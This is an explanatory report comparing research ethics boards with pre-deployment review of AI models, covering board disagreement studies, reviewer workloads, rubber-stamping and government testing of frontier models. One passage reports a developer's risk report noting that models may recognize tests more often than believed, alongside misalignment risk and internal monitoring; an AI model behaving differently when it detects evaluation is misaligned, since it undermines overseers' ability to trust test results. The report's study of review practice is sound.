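# Reviewing AI systems before deployment at scale: what research ethics boards show about consistency, speed and rubber-stamping

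## What is pre-deployment review, and when is it only a formality?

Pre-deployment review means examining an AI model, or a planned use of one, before it reaches the people it could affect. An examination counts as pre-deployment review only if it ends before the release and can still change or stop the release. The practice is new, and the number of AI systems is growing faster than the number of people who can examine them.

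Researchers in medicine and psychology have worked under a similar arrangement for half a century. Before starting a study on people, they must usually get approval from an ethics board, a committee that reads the study plan and decides whether the study may go ahead. This committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in the United Kingdom. Ethics boards are old and numerous enough that scholars and auditors have studied how much they disagree, how long they take, and how their reading changes when they have more plans to review. AI review has no record that long, which is why this report compares the two.

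The American boards grew out of a scandal over a study at Tuskegee. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of African American men there, some of them with syphilis, and withheld penicillin long after it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A commission created under that act wrote the Belmont Report (1979), which bases research ethics on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies adopted in 1991 and have since revised, turns those principles into duties for researchers and boards.

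### One study through an ethics board

In a hypothetical study, a hospital physician wants to know whether a drug for high blood pressure also prevents migraine. The physician writes a protocol, a study plan that states who will take part, what they will take, what could go wrong and who will watch for it. The physician then submits the protocol to the hospital's ethics board with the consent form that participants will sign.

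Someone must then choose how deeply to review it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the levels. Exempt research, such as an anonymous survey, generally needs no board review, though a few exempt categories get a limited check, mostly of privacy. Expedited review, which the chair or one experienced member can do alone, is for minor changes to approved studies and for listed kinds of research with no more than "minimal risk", meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. Everything else goes to the full board, including the migraine trial, because it gives people a drug they would not otherwise take.

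A full board has at least five members. At least one must be a nonscientist, and at least one must come from outside the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. Approval requires a majority of the members to attend and a majority of those present to vote in favor.

Board members vote on fairly definite criteria. They must find that the design keeps the risks to participants as low as it can, for instance by relying on blood tests that patients are having anyway. They must also find the remaining risks reasonable against the expected benefits, both to the participants and to knowledge. The selection of participants must be fair, and each participant must give informed consent, based on what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. Where it matters, the board also looks at privacy and the plan for monitoring safety. It should not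 consider the long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

The board can approve the protocol, require changes, or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give its reasons in writing and let the physician respond. An expedited reviewer has all the board's powers except disapproval, which requires a convened board. Hospital officials can still block an approved study, but they cannot allow one to proceed without the board's approval.

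The board continues to oversee the trial after approving it. The physician must bring any change in the protocol back to the board before making it, unless participants are in immediate danger. The board reviews the trial at least once a year until little but data analysis is left, and it can suspend the trial if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Studies that went through expedited review are generally exempt from this yearly review.

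British committees are set up somewhat differently. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since April 2026, the members are volunteers whom national bodies appoint independently of their employers, and the committee does not belong to the hospital or university that runs the study. Normally no more than one committee reviews a proposal, however many hospitals take part. The committee is not expected to reconsider the quality of the science, which is the job of the study's sponsor, whereas an American board must satisfy itself that the design is sound. The British committee also takes the applicant's information "on trust", without investigating whether it is true.

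The British process also has deadlines. For studies that do not test a medicine, the Health Research Authority (HRA) guidance *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* sets a maximum of 30 days from a valid application to a first opinion. That opinion can be favorable, favorable with conditions, provisional with a request for more information, or unfavorable. A sponsor has 60 days to answer a request, and the committee then has 10 days to decide. Studies that raise no material ethical issues go to a sub-committee, which may work by email, according to the HRA.

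### One AI model from tests to release

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time). Anthropic built the model, tested it and decided to release it, so the applicant and the review board were not separate.

AI companies publish their test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's system card for this model describes a set of pre-deployment evaluations, starting with those under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic judged the model its most capable so far, and dangerous in the wrong hands in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

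So Anthropic released the model with conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but an older, less capable model answered queries on some risky topics, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This is similar to an ethics board approving a study with required changes.

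The fullest argument about risk came later, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is dated August and covers Mythos 5 two months after its launch. Its argument is a chain of claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. One stated limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Much of the report concerns the company's own use of its models, including a review before internal use begins, automated monitoring afterwards, and measures that block some actions outright. This is closer to the migraine trial's continuing review than to its first vote.

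Anthropic soon released version 5.1 in the same two forms, after another round of evaluations, and version 5.2 followed on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newest system card, says the card includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and an assessment of alignment risk written as a set of changes to an earlier one. With three releases in five months, a yearly re-review of the June model would have come after two newer models were already out.

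All of this is review of a model, which covers what the system can do and how it misbehaves, regardless of who uses it. Review of a use looks at what happens when, for example, a particular hospital applies a system to its own patients to make one kind of decision. Anthropic does a little of this too. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos. Someone then has to judge who they are and what they want it for. The maker of a general model doesn't review most of its uses this way.

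Many American hospitals used an algorithm to pick out patients with complex health needs, and it underestimated the future needs of Black patients. No ethics board oversaw it because the hospitals were using it for case management, not for research, the pathologist Brian Jackson points out in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Such a tool can look accurate on average and still rank one group of patients too low, and people who review how the hospital uses the ranking are best placed to notice.

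### How far the comparison carries

Few people have the expertise to sit on an ethics board or review an AI system. Both kinds of reviewer are supposed to give permission before anyone is exposed, so any delay in reading delays release. They also know far less than the applicant, which British committees openly accept when they take applications on trust. The gap may be wider with AI. Jackson worries that board members do not know what to ask about a system whose risks sit inside a "black box", and that the vendor may not volunteer the answers.

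Research protocols and AI models differ in other ways too. Researchers need permission to change a protocol, whereas developers update a model after approval or replace it within months. A protocol also describes one study, while a general model serves thousands of uses that nobody listed during review. Boards protect participants, a group they can define in advance and whose consent they can require, but an AI system can harm people who never used it, such as the owner of a computer that somebody else attacks with its help. AI review does have one advantage. Researchers can't rehearse a clinical trial, but testers can repeatedly run a model through thousands of automated trial tasks before any member of the public sees it.

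Evidence from ethics boards about how reviewers disagree, hurry, or defer to the applicant should therefore apply to AI review better than evidence that depends on what is being reviewed staying the same.

People have been proposing review boards for AI for years, often modeled on the institutional review board (IRB). Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, complained that the proposals left out practical details, such as who sits on the board, whether it is local, national or international, and whether it can stop a project. Jordan bases his proposed committee on the institutional biosafety committee, which oversees research with recombinant DNA, adds features from the boards for human and animal research, and sets the depth of review by the risk of the project.

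*Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2021) asks whether IRBs are able to oversee such research and recommends several changes. The most important, as Phoebe Friesen explained it to Relias Media, is to base the need for review on risk and uncertainty rather than on whether a project counts as "research". The hospital algorithm would then have needed review. This change would require new regulation, since no board can widen its own remit that far, and would presumably send many more cases to the same reviewers. Friesen and colleagues also wanted boards to have clear authority over approval and to make their decisions openly. They had in mind technology companies, where many of the new boards are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view".

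At Stanford, Margaret Levi and colleagues proposed adding a second process, the Ethics and Society Review, alongside the existing IRB. Researchers write a short statement of how their project might harm society and what they will do about it, staff sort the statements, and a faculty panel discusses the ones that need it. Levi's reason was that the law prohibits IRBs from weighing downstream consequences. HHS's wording is a little softer (boards "should not consider" them among the risks of the research), but it probably has much the same effect on what boards discuss.

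### Throughput, consistency and meaningfulness

Any scheme for reviewing more AI systems has to aim for throughput, consistency and meaningful review. Throughput is the number of cases a given group of reviewers can decide in a set time. Consistency means that the same case gets the same decision whoever reviews it. A review is meaningful if it could have changed the outcome, which means the reviewers would have found out and acted if the case had been worse.

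A review process can easily be fast, consistent or good at spotting danger, and even two of these at once. A board that approves everything on the day it arrives is very fast and perfectly consistent. A checklist gives much the same result but looks more respectable, because two people ticking off the same items will nearly always agree, whether or not the items have anything to do with the danger. Long discussion among experts makes it more likely that somebody spots the danger, but it is slow, and experts who think for themselves will sometimes disagree.

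Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to a different decision. The approval rate doesn't reveal whether this is happening, though people often use it to check. Two hypothetical boards show why.

The first board decides on 200 protocols in a year and approves 196. It considers 25 protocols at each two-hour meeting, which leaves less than five minutes for each one. One member checks only that the consent form has all its required paragraphs before the chair calls the vote, so the board would approve a protocol with ten times the safe dose.

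The second board also decides 200 applications and approves 196. Its staff talk to researchers before they submit anything, and in the past year these talks led 40 researchers to lower a dose, drop a vulnerable group from the study, or abandon the idea. Those early versions aren't counted. Because researchers know what the board will look for, most applications arrive in good order, and the members still read them closely enough to catch a problem with the dose.

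Both boards approve 98%. They differ only in what would have happened to a bad protocol, and the approval rate carries no information about that. The rate is even less use for expedited review, where the reviewer has no power to disapprove in the first place. (Rejections are not proof of care either. A board can send things back all day over missing signatures.)

Required changes are somewhat better evidence, because they suggest that the review had an effect. But a change may be trivial, or the applicant may have planned it anyway. The safeguards on Fable 5 considerably affect what the public can do with the model, but an outsider cannot tell from the terms of the release whether the tests led Anthropic to add them or the company had already decided to.

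A more direct way to find out is to submit a bad case. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO investigators had submitted a protocol for a fictitious surgical device to three independent boards, meaning boards unattached to any research institution. One board approved it unanimously, and its minutes recorded the view that the study was "probably very safe". To an outsider, this approval looked like any other. A member of another board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

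The two federal offices that oversee American research ethics boards inspect whether the boards follow regulations. The Government Accountability Office found that, as of 2023, neither office had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure this.

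## How much AI is waiting for review, and who reviews it?

Governments test a few dozen of the most capable AI models, companies review their own products before launch, and hospitals and public agencies decide whether to use tools that vendors or their own staff propose. Some reviewers count models and others count evaluations, devices or uses, so nobody can add their totals into a single backlog.

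### Governments that test frontier models

The US government tests frontier models at a small center in the Commerce Department. The center recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, bringing the total to five companies.

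The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, said that month that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow tests after release, which don't count as pre-deployment review, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were done after release.

The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The center still publishes guidance on evaluation methods, though this doesn't show how a given model performed. On November 24, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*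 (2026), it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second American process. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, giving several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark to test how capable models are in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

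In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for the companies that make such models. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". The government and the company choose together which partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

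The 30 days are the maximum time before release to partners, which may come well before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). British ethics committees also have a deadline, but they must give at least a first opinion by then, while the order doesn't require an opinion from anyone. It sets out no procedure if testers find something alarming on day 29, and it rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government can still try to persuade the company, or argue for a short list of partners.

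The order's test is also narrow. A model that was very good at helping people make a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). More than a month later, nothing had changed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

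The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and got 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus writes that nearly everything of interest in them was blacked out (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

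Outsiders therefore can't tell how many covered frontier models there are, how many have been through the process, or what would make a model covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of "covered frontier model" and no criteria for trusted partners, and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. Ethics boards mostly meet in private too, but anyone can read the criteria they vote on.

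Britain's AI Security Institute is larger and has published more. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The trade association techUK reported in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the institute evaluated over 30 models in its first two years, including some open-source ones.

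The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the same figure, "more than 30", in its annual report seven months later (DSIT, 2026). It may have reused the old number. Either way, 30 is a minimum, and it doesn't show how many models the institute has tested in 2026.

The institute also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Unlike a researcher, who can't start a study without submitting the protocol to an ethics board, a company can release a model without submitting it to the institute. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a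 month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

The tests can still help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release, and a developer that hears of a vulnerability in time will often want to fix it. But the review depends on the developer agreeing to provide the model and to make any changes.

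California relies on disclosure instead. It passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Under the act, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

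SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Any developer of a new frontier model must also publish a report on the model by the time it releases it. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. But the law doesn't require any outside evaluation, and no official has to approve the release.

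A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing its report on the same day as the model, which leaves outsiders no time for review before release. The law is therefore better described as a disclosure law than as pre-deployment review. It may still improve review inside the company, since staff who know that the state can check their claims have a reason to make them carefully. Its effect depends heavily on choices California has yet to settle, which according to Ziosi and colleagues include how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies the rules should cover.

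### Reviews inside companies and other organizations

Governments test only the most capable models. For nearly everything else, the organization that builds or uses the system reviews it, if anyone does. A few organizations describe their review procedures publicly, but most don't, so researchers have had to ask the people involved.

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, nonprofits and universities for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, before most organizations had much generative AI to review. The researchers recruited partly at a conference on fairness in algorithms and chose people who were likely to take part in responsible-AI work, so organizations that review nothing are probably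 underrepresented.

Eight of the 17 had what the study calls an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how an organization develops and uses algorithms. None of the boards had that name, and they differed a good deal.

| Board | What it reviews | How it decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Cases according to risk | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide | Not yet determined |
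| Health, first | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before use |
| Health, second | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health, third | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews done and their outcomes |
| Health, fourth | What developers ask it to | No power to decide | Not specified |
| Finance, first | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings still unresolved |
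| Finance, second | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards could stop a project. All five were in health or finance, where organizations were used to regulators and already had risk committees. The boards in government and technology only gave advice. Eight boards is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that organizations used to formal review find it easier to give a new board real power. Ten interviewees cited fitting in with existing oversight as a reason such efforts succeed, more than cited any other reason.

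The time to approval varied even more. An interviewee in finance said that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organization, a tool that worked with electronic health records could need over a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. (These are calendar times. They don't show how many hours anybody spent reading.)

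Some boards had already changed their methods to cope with the work. Two of the larger ones, with 12 or more members, gave reviews to subcommittees of three or four. Another had required every developer to present in person, but dropped this when scheduling became too hard and now reviews the papers asynchronously. Five of the eight relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was difficult to get contributions on time from people with other main jobs. Ethics boards also struggle to get timely contributions from members who have other main jobs.

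An alternative is to let one executive decide. Four interviewees worked in organizations that had such a person, and they liked the speed and clear responsibility. They and others worried that one person would have too much to review, too narrow a range of knowledge, and possibly a conflict of interest. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 850 organizations in which 56% relied entirely on a chief data officer or someone similar, so this may have been the usual arrangement.

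Hardly any interviewees from four health and finance organizations could say what success would look like. They counted things like reviews, approvals and registered tools, but none named a level that would be good enough. One suggested a strong brand and not being sued. A count of approvals has the same weakness as the approval rate of the two hypothetical boards. The number of problems caught before use would be a much better measure, and two interviewees wanted to start tracking it.

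The interviewees did not think ethics boards could simply take over this work. Three reported using a board somewhere in the process, but nobody considered that sufficient. Ethics boards are limited to research, and the interviewees added that data projects are often exempt and that the boards are not set up to monitor a tool for years after approval.

Hadley and colleagues give no caseloads, so the study can't show whether a board that "reviews everything" sees ten algorithms a year or a thousand. The caseload greatly affects how closely members can look at each algorithm.

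### Hospitals, medical devices and public agencies

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has described its reviews in unusual detail. Its FURM assessments check whether a proposed AI system would be fair, useful and reliable (the M stands for "models"). An ethical review looks for conflicts between what patients, clinicians and others want from the tool. Simulations estimate how useful it would be in practice, since flagging 50 patients a day does little good if the nurses only have time to call five. The team also projects the costs, checks whether the hospital's computer systems can run the tool, and plans how to monitor it once it is in use.

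In 2024 the Stanford team reported on six of these assessments, covering tools that would each affect between several dozen and tens of thousands of patients a year. Two of the six had moved on to planning and implementation. The assessments review how a tool will be used, which was never done for the algorithm for complex health needs. Each one takes a lot of work, and a small hospital may not have a data science team to do it.

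Some hospital tools are medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorize before anyone can sell them. By January 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI. China requires providers of many public generative AI services to register them, and had registered 346 by the end of March 2025. Both are running totals, so they are higher by now. Unlike CAISI and the AI Security Institute, the FDA and the Chinese regulator can legally keep a product from the public.

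American federal agencies report their uses of AI in an inventory. The 2024 edition had more than 1,700 entries, over twice as many as the year before. A listed use may still be in development, and its entry doesn't show that anyone examined it closely.

### How many hours the reviewers have

A reviewer's yearly workload is the number of cases times the hours each case takes. The AI Security Institute publishes the totals needed to estimate this, but not the hours per case. We can still work out the most those hours could be.

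Thirty models in two years is 15 a year. If 100 technical staff each work 1,600 hours a year, that is 160,000 hours in total, or about 10,700 per model. The true figure must be well below that, because the staff also do research and maintain Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. If they spend a quarter of their time testing models (a guess), each model gets about 2,700 hours.

So the institute seems to have plenty of time on average, but models don't arrive at even intervals, and a test has to finish within the review window to affect the release. One person works about 160 hours in 30 days, so 2,700 hours of testing would take 17 people. If three companies sent models in the same month, the institute would need about 50 people, half its technical staff.

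The American center has a much smaller budget. If its 40 evaluations took about two years, its whole current budget would come to $500,000 per evaluation, compared with £4.4 million per model at the British institute. That probably exaggerates how much more deeply the institute tests, since the center may count several evaluations of one model separately. It would help to know how many tests at either place ended before release, and how often a developer changed or delayed a model because of a test.

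Reviewing uses would take far more people. If the institute's staff spent the same quarter of their time on the 1,700 uses in the federal inventory, each use would get about 24 hours, or three working days, a year. That might be enough for a tool that sorts mail, but it seems too little for one that helps decide who gets a benefit. The inventory covers only federal agencies. The United States has no common register of the AI tools that hospitals and private companies use, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

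## Do ethics boards given the same proposal reach the same decision?

In Britain, a study normally goes to one ethics committee, so nobody finds out whether another committee would have decided differently. The same is true when a company shows its AI model to a single evaluator. Measuring how much the decision depends on the reviewer requires sending the same case to several reviewers, and researchers have done this with ethics boards a number of times.

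### How often the verdicts differ

One such test used a real trial planned for premature babies. These babies often need blood transfusions, and some doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion because they worry that feeding may cause necrotizing enterocolitis, a gut disease that kills about one in three of the babies who get it. Other doctors think stopping is more dangerous. British hospitals do both, and the trial would compare the two practices in about 4,500 babies.

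For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application for the trial to 12 British committees. They particularly wanted to know whether committees would accept opt-out consent, in which staff would explain the trial to parents and give them a two-page information sheet, and the baby would take part unless the parents objected. Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because of the opt-out consent, which one of them called "recruitment without consent". Several of the other committees had raised no concern about it.

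A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two committees, picked at random, give different verdicts. The 12 committees split nine to three on whether to approve the trial, so 27 of the 66 possible pairs disagreed, or 41%. An even split would have given 55%, the highest possible figure.

The committees treated the application as real and could question the researchers, who attended six of the meetings and were available by telephone for the rest. But the HRA had invited 88 committees to take part in a blind test, and only 27 agreed. Those 27 knew they would be tested, but not on which application. Four administrators spotted the duplicate, and the HRA told them it was the test. Committees that volunteer for a comparison may be more careful than the 61 that didn't, so the result may not hold for all 88. The sample of twelve is also small, so the share of all committees that would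 reject this trial could easily be 10% or 50%.

The researchers had also decided in advance not to compromise on opt-out consent. Two of the three committees that rejected the trial had asked for an ordinary consent form. Most applicants would presumably have agreed, in which case 11 of the 12 committees might have approved and only 17% of pairs would have split, instead of 41%.

The HRA also runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debate. With the researchers' permission, it sends a real application that has already been reviewed to around 20 committees. They review it at their meetings and send in their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. In the other, 20 committees considered a study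 of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who sleep beside a parent.

These committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, and they couldn't question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe noticed that some seemed to overcompensate by raising a great many points, while others said surprisingly little. The final decisions would probably have been different if the committees could have talked to the applicants. In the neonatal study, one committee first said that opt-out consent did not seem ethical, but accepted it after seeing more evidence.

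*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) covers a more ordinary mix of applications than the herbal medicine, sleep box and neonatal studies, which all had something unusual about them. For a year from February 2004, three committees in the English Midlands each reviewed the same 18 applications. Each committee was responsible for six and received the other 12 as unlabeled dummies among its real work. All three gave the same verdict on 11 of the 18. One application got three different verdicts: provisional, unfavorable, and outside the committee's remit.

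| What the committees reviewed | Committees | Verdicts | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal trial | 12 | 9 favorable, 3 unfavorable | 27 of 66 (41%) |
| Herbal medicine trial | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 54 of 105 (51%) |
| Sleep box study | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 75 of 190 (39%) |
| 18 assorted applications | 3 | Same on 11, different on 7 | 15 of 54 (28%) |

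Much of the agreement on the 18 applications could have arisen by chance. If the single favorable opinion counts as provisional, the committees agreed in 76% of pairs. But 80% of their opinions were provisional, and given how common each verdict was, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 66% of pairs. The committees therefore exceeded chance by about 10 percentage points, out of a possible 34. Dividing 10 by 34 gives roughly the statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Angell and colleagues put kappa at 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.73. With so few applications, they could conclude only that agreement was probably better than chance.

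Committees disagreed more about the three unusual studies than about the ordinary mix. If a review body reports high agreement across its whole caseload, the main reason may be that most of its cases were easy.

### Different reasons behind the same verdict

Two committees can both give a provisional opinion but ask for quite different changes. Trace and Kolstoe measured this by sorting the comments in the minutes into themes, such as the limits of confidentiality or the use of a placebo. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 themes between them, but only eight of those came up in more than half the committees. The sleep box study produced 87 themes, and 14 of them came up in at least half the committees.

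Trace and Kolstoe turned these counts into a consistency score. They define a "top theme" as one that more than half the committees raised, though their lists include a few that exactly half raised. A committee's score is the share of the themes it raised that were top themes. One committee raised 10 themes about the neonatal trial, six of them top themes, and scored 0.60, the highest of the 47 scores in the three studies. Two committees each raised 35 themes about the herbal medicine trial, only five of them top themes, and scored 0.14.

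The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the neonatal trial, so between two-thirds and three-quarters of the themes in a typical committee's minutes were ones most other committees never mentioned.

However, a committee's score falls when it raises concerns outside the top themes. One committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes about the sleep box, plus 24 others, and scored 0.35. Another raised only seven of the 14, plus nine others, but was rated more consistent, at 0.44. A committee would lose points for being the only one to notice a real danger, but not for commenting on typing errors and formatting, which were a top theme. The score is a reasonable measure of how far committees raise the same issues, but it shouldn't be used to measure how well they review.

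Even the nine committees that approved the neonatal trial wanted different conditions. One wanted staff to record the parents' choice in the paper notes, while another accepted an electronic record. One worried that asking parents to sign an opt-out form would put pressure on them, while another wanted to add an opt-out form for parents to keep. One of the 12 committees wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten to follow national guidance, so that nothing was missing, and another found it rather long and complex.

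In the United States, *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) also found differences among 16 boards whose institutions were taking part in the same trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part. Only three of the 16 consent forms contained all the basic elements of informed consent listed in federal regulations, and two lacked four of them. A board that had refused the trial would not have been in the sample, so the study can't show how often boards refuse.

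In 2003, McWilliams and colleagues described how 31 boards handled one genetic epidemiology study. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high, according to a summary by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 full review, so two boards picked at random would have chosen different levels 36% of the time. Ten did not require children's assent. The disagreement about risk probably matters most, because the risk rating helps determine whether one person or a whole board reads the study. Both American comparisons are more than 20 years old, and the government has since revised the Common Rule, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

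### Why boards disagree

Boards disagree partly because the criteria are vague. US regulations don't specify how much risk is reasonable for a given benefit. More technical rules are also open to interpretation. Committees reviewing the herbal medicine trial interpreted the word "storage" in the UK's Human Tissue Act differently, and so disagreed about whether the Act covered the material the researchers would collect.

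When rules leave room for judgment, boards tend to rely on their own past cases. Laura Stark observed and recorded meetings of three American boards and described her findings at a National Academies workshop. *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, the workshop summary, reports that members compared new protocols with ones they had already decided on, which Stark calls local precedents, and rarely started from broad rules such as the Common Rule.

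Boards can review the same proposal differently because they have learned from different experiences. Suppose a board once approved a telephone survey about drug use, and a participant's employer overheard one of the calls. That board will probably ask every later applicant how they will keep calls private. A board that never had such a complaint may not think to ask.

Stark also gave 18 boards a made-up proposal for testing whether companies screen ex-convicts by race. Their responses were "very different", according to an interview with Stark in Inside Higher Ed. Yet she found that boards nearly always vote unanimously. Members who disagree at first reach a genuine consensus, and the most persuasive are those whom colleagues regard as experts on the topic. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that another board would agree, because a board with a different expert might have reached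 the opposite decision.

Personal preference also contributes to the differences. Committees raised 37 themes about the participant information sheet for the herbal medicine trial, but only four of these came up in more than a third of the committees. This made Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some themes reflected the tastes of particular committees or members. Stark noticed that board members care a lot about spelling mistakes because they take them as a sign that the researcher might also be careless with doses.

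There is not much evidence for the argument, common among defenders of local review, that communities have different values and boards should reflect them. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, an interview study, found that the examples people gave often seemed to reflect local knowledge, such as knowing the investigator, rather than local values. It also notes that nobody had published systematic data on how often community values differ. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) compared the 54 letters that the three Midlands committees wrote about their 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common problem in the letters, and community considerations came up least.

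The British comparisons are also evidence against local values as the explanation for the disagreement. The three Midlands committees worked in the same health authority and still disagreed about seven applications. Each of the 12 committees that saw the neonatal trial would have been deciding for hospitals all over the country, so its locality was no reason to decide differently from the others.

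Boards within one institution can also disagree. Ohio State University has several boards and a policy committee that sometimes discusses their inconsistent decisions, according to Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*. If one board approves a study with no questions and another asks for many changes, an official there wonders whether the first board is approving research that is too risky.

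### Whether disagreement is a fault

*Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* defends the variation, arguing that it gives reasonable people a chance to disagree about important topics, discuss why, and reach something like a public consensus. This only works if boards see each other's decisions, so the essay suggests routine review across boards and public comment on decisions.

*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. Following an algorithm ensures consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while using discretion lets those factors in but leads to inconsistent decisions. The paper compares ethics review with criminal sentencing, where a judge who must give everyone the same sentence for the same offense can't consider the circumstances.

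This defense fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The neonatal trial raised a real moral disagreement about whether parents have consented if they understood an explanation of the trial and didn't object. Parents who had helped to design the trial thought that this opt-out consent was appropriate, but three committees thought it wasn't. In contrast, 13 of the 16 American consent forms lacked elements that the regulations specify, which was more likely an oversight than a matter of principle.

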